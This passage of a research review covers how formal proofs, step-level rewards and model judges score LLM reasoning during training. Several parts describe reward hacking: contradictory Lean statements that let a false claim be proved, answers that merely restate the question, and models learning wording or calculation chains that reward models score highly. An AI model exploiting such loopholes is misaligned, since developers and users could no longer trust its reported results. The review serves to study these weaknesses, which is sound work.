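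*ProofGap* (2026) takes written solutions to university exercises and asks models to prove either one missing step or the complete exercise in formal language. With eight tries, five general-purpose models filled between 72.5 and 92.5 per cent of the gaps in problems about ordinary integrals. Of the 40 exercises those gaps came from, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each proved one, and the other three models proved none. Rewarding only complete formal proofs would have given these models almost nothing to learn from on such exercises, however well they handled the individual steps.

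A simpler formal language avoids some of these difficulties. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) wrote problems in abstract logic and used a proof language whose rules fit in a short prompt. Their checker tolerates small slips in notation and finds the first real error. On one proof-writing task, o4-mini scored 6 per cent and o3 22 per cent, although OpenAI had reported 99.5 per cent for o4-mini on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

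That contrast doesn't show that o4-mini guessed its contest answers, since guessing would almost never score 99.5 per cent. Writing long proofs in an unfamiliar notation is a different skill from solving contest problems. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often wrote a faulty step that they rejected when given it on its own. Some failures therefore come from trouble applying a rule consistently through a long proof, even when the model can apply it to a single step.

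### The formal statement and the stated answer

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal claim, but not that the claim matches the original question. Suppose someone translates the coat problem and uses the same symbol, p, for the price after the rise and the price after the cut. The translation then contains two contradictory assumptions, that p is 240 and that p is 192. Every claim follows from a contradiction, so a model could prove that the coat costs 200 dollars, and Lean would accept the proof.

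Such faults are common in benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) recorded 4,833 findings in five Lean benchmarks and confirmed 398 of them by mechanical proof. Some statements were so weak or contradictory that a proof meant nothing, and some test programs had loopholes, both of which inflate scores. Other statements were impossible to prove as written, which lowers scores. One problem can produce several findings, so the total doesn't show what share of the problems was affected.

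Questions that ask for a value have a further weakness if the model may write any expression as its answer. It could answer the coat question with "200 × 1.2 × 0.8", and Lean would accept a one-line proof that this equals the final price, although the model has only restated the question. The developer has to specify the form of the answer, such as a single number, and enforce it with a program.

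When a model also translates the question, its mistakes add to the reward errors. Gupta and Joshi describe JURY-RL, a method that trains models without an answer key. It takes the most common answer among a model's responses, translates the question and that answer into Lean, and looks for a proof. The answers it accepted were correct 84.5 per cent of the time, against at least 99 per cent for rule-based comparison with a key in mathematics. Formal checking is therefore a poor replacement for a reliable key if the only aim is to confirm the answer. It can be very useful when there is no key, since models trained with JURY-RL averaged about the same over nine benchmarks as models trained with correct answers (35.40 against 35.56 in one case).

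### Do step-level rewards improve reasoning?

Rewarding individual steps gives partial credit to a proof that goes wrong near the end. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *VeriLogic*, on logic questions whose answer is "true", "false" or "unknown". In each response, the model argues in one section that the claim is true, in a second that it is false, and in a third that the premises settle neither. The first two sections each include a Lean proof. The whole response earns a reward for the right answer and format. Each section also earns its own reward for its conclusion, for consistency with the rest of the response and, in the first two sections, for a valid proof.

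| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 90.00 |
| Random rewards | 91.94 |
| Answer and format only | 92.70 |
| Answer and format, plus rewards for each section | 93.67 |
| Rewards for the "true" and "false" sections swapped | 72.75 |

The section rewards added about one point. With 1,700 test questions, the standard error of each score is about 0.6 points, so chance could explain much of that increase. The swapped version shows that wrong section rewards can have a large effect, but it doesn't show that the correct ones improved the reasoning. Training with random rewards produced more than two-thirds of the gain from answer-only training, as it had for an older Qwen model on MATH-500. The complete system reached 96.53 per cent, but it also used Lean's error messages to repair proofs during the test.

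Chen and colleagues report only answer accuracy in their main results, and a blind guess among three answers is right a third of the time. The proof check also doesn't cover "unknown", so a model that gives that answer when it is stuck can still earn the answer reward by luck. To prove "unknown", a model would need to describe one situation in which the premises and the claim all hold, and another in which the premises hold but the claim fails.

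A step-level reward can raise accuracy while the written reasoning gets worse. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They rewarded one version for calculations that matched those in the reference solution and another only for the final answer. The first reached 63.7 per cent accuracy and the second 53.8 per cent. But when they assessed the reasoning on 45 questions, they found it valid in only 22 per cent of the first version's responses, compared with 40 per cent for the second and 56 per cent before training.

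They write in their summary that step rewards made reasoning more valid, but their figures contradict this. The two trained models differ by eight responses on 45 questions, which may be chance. Another plausible explanation is that the reward compared numbers, not the logic connecting them, and the model learned to write long chains of calculations that sometimes contradicted each other. A reward weighted 90 per cent on steps and 10 per cent on the answer did better on validity, at 60 per cent, with an accuracy of 61.1.

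Developers who lack reference steps often use a process reward model, which is trained to score each step. Gupta and Joshi report that when Tiwari and colleagues trained a model with such rewards, 43 per cent of the gain in reward disappeared once they rephrased its responses. The rephrasing was meant to leave the mathematics unchanged, so that part of the gain came from wording that the reward model scored highly. The other 57 per cent doesn't prove that the reasoning improved, because a reward model can also misjudge the content.

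The damage was much greater in another experiment in the same review. When Agrawal and colleagues used a process reward model to score whole responses from a 1.5B model, the 1.5B model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1 to 31.2 per cent. They avoided this by using the reward model only on questions where every rollout had the wrong answer. The step scores then add a signal that answer-only training lacks, without changing the rewards on other questions.

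### Costs and tasks without proofs

Grading every proof takes far more time and money than comparing answers. Dekoninck and colleagues' 13 human graders needed four weeks to grade about 5,000 proofs. Grading the 292 test proofs cost about $118 with GPT-5 and under $4 with the less accurate Qwen3-235B. In training, sixteen rollouts for each of DAPO's 17,000 problems would produce 272,000 solutions. At GPT-5's 2025 price, grading each solution once would cost about $110,000 if the $118 paid for one reading of each proof, or about $22,000 if it paid for the five readings in their majority vote. Checking a proof in Lean costs much less, but writing a formal proof takes the model more work, and someone has to make sure that the translation is right.

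Many questions have no formal proof. A doctor infers a diagnosis from symptoms and probabilities, and no set of axioms settles where someone took a photograph or how a small dog is likely to behave. Formal logic can check whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, but someone still has to establish that the premises are true. Multiple-choice questions are also common in these fields, so formal proof offers the least help where answer-only checking is weakest.

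Developers can instead give a model judge a rubric, a list of points that a good response should contain. According to Gupta and Joshi, a weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3 per cent of the points that a panel of stronger models judged unmet in medical responses, and 19.8 per cent in science responses. During training with the weak medical judge, the share of new credits that were wrong grew from 39 to 65 per cent. This share did not grow with a stronger judge, but judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4 per cent of the prompts.
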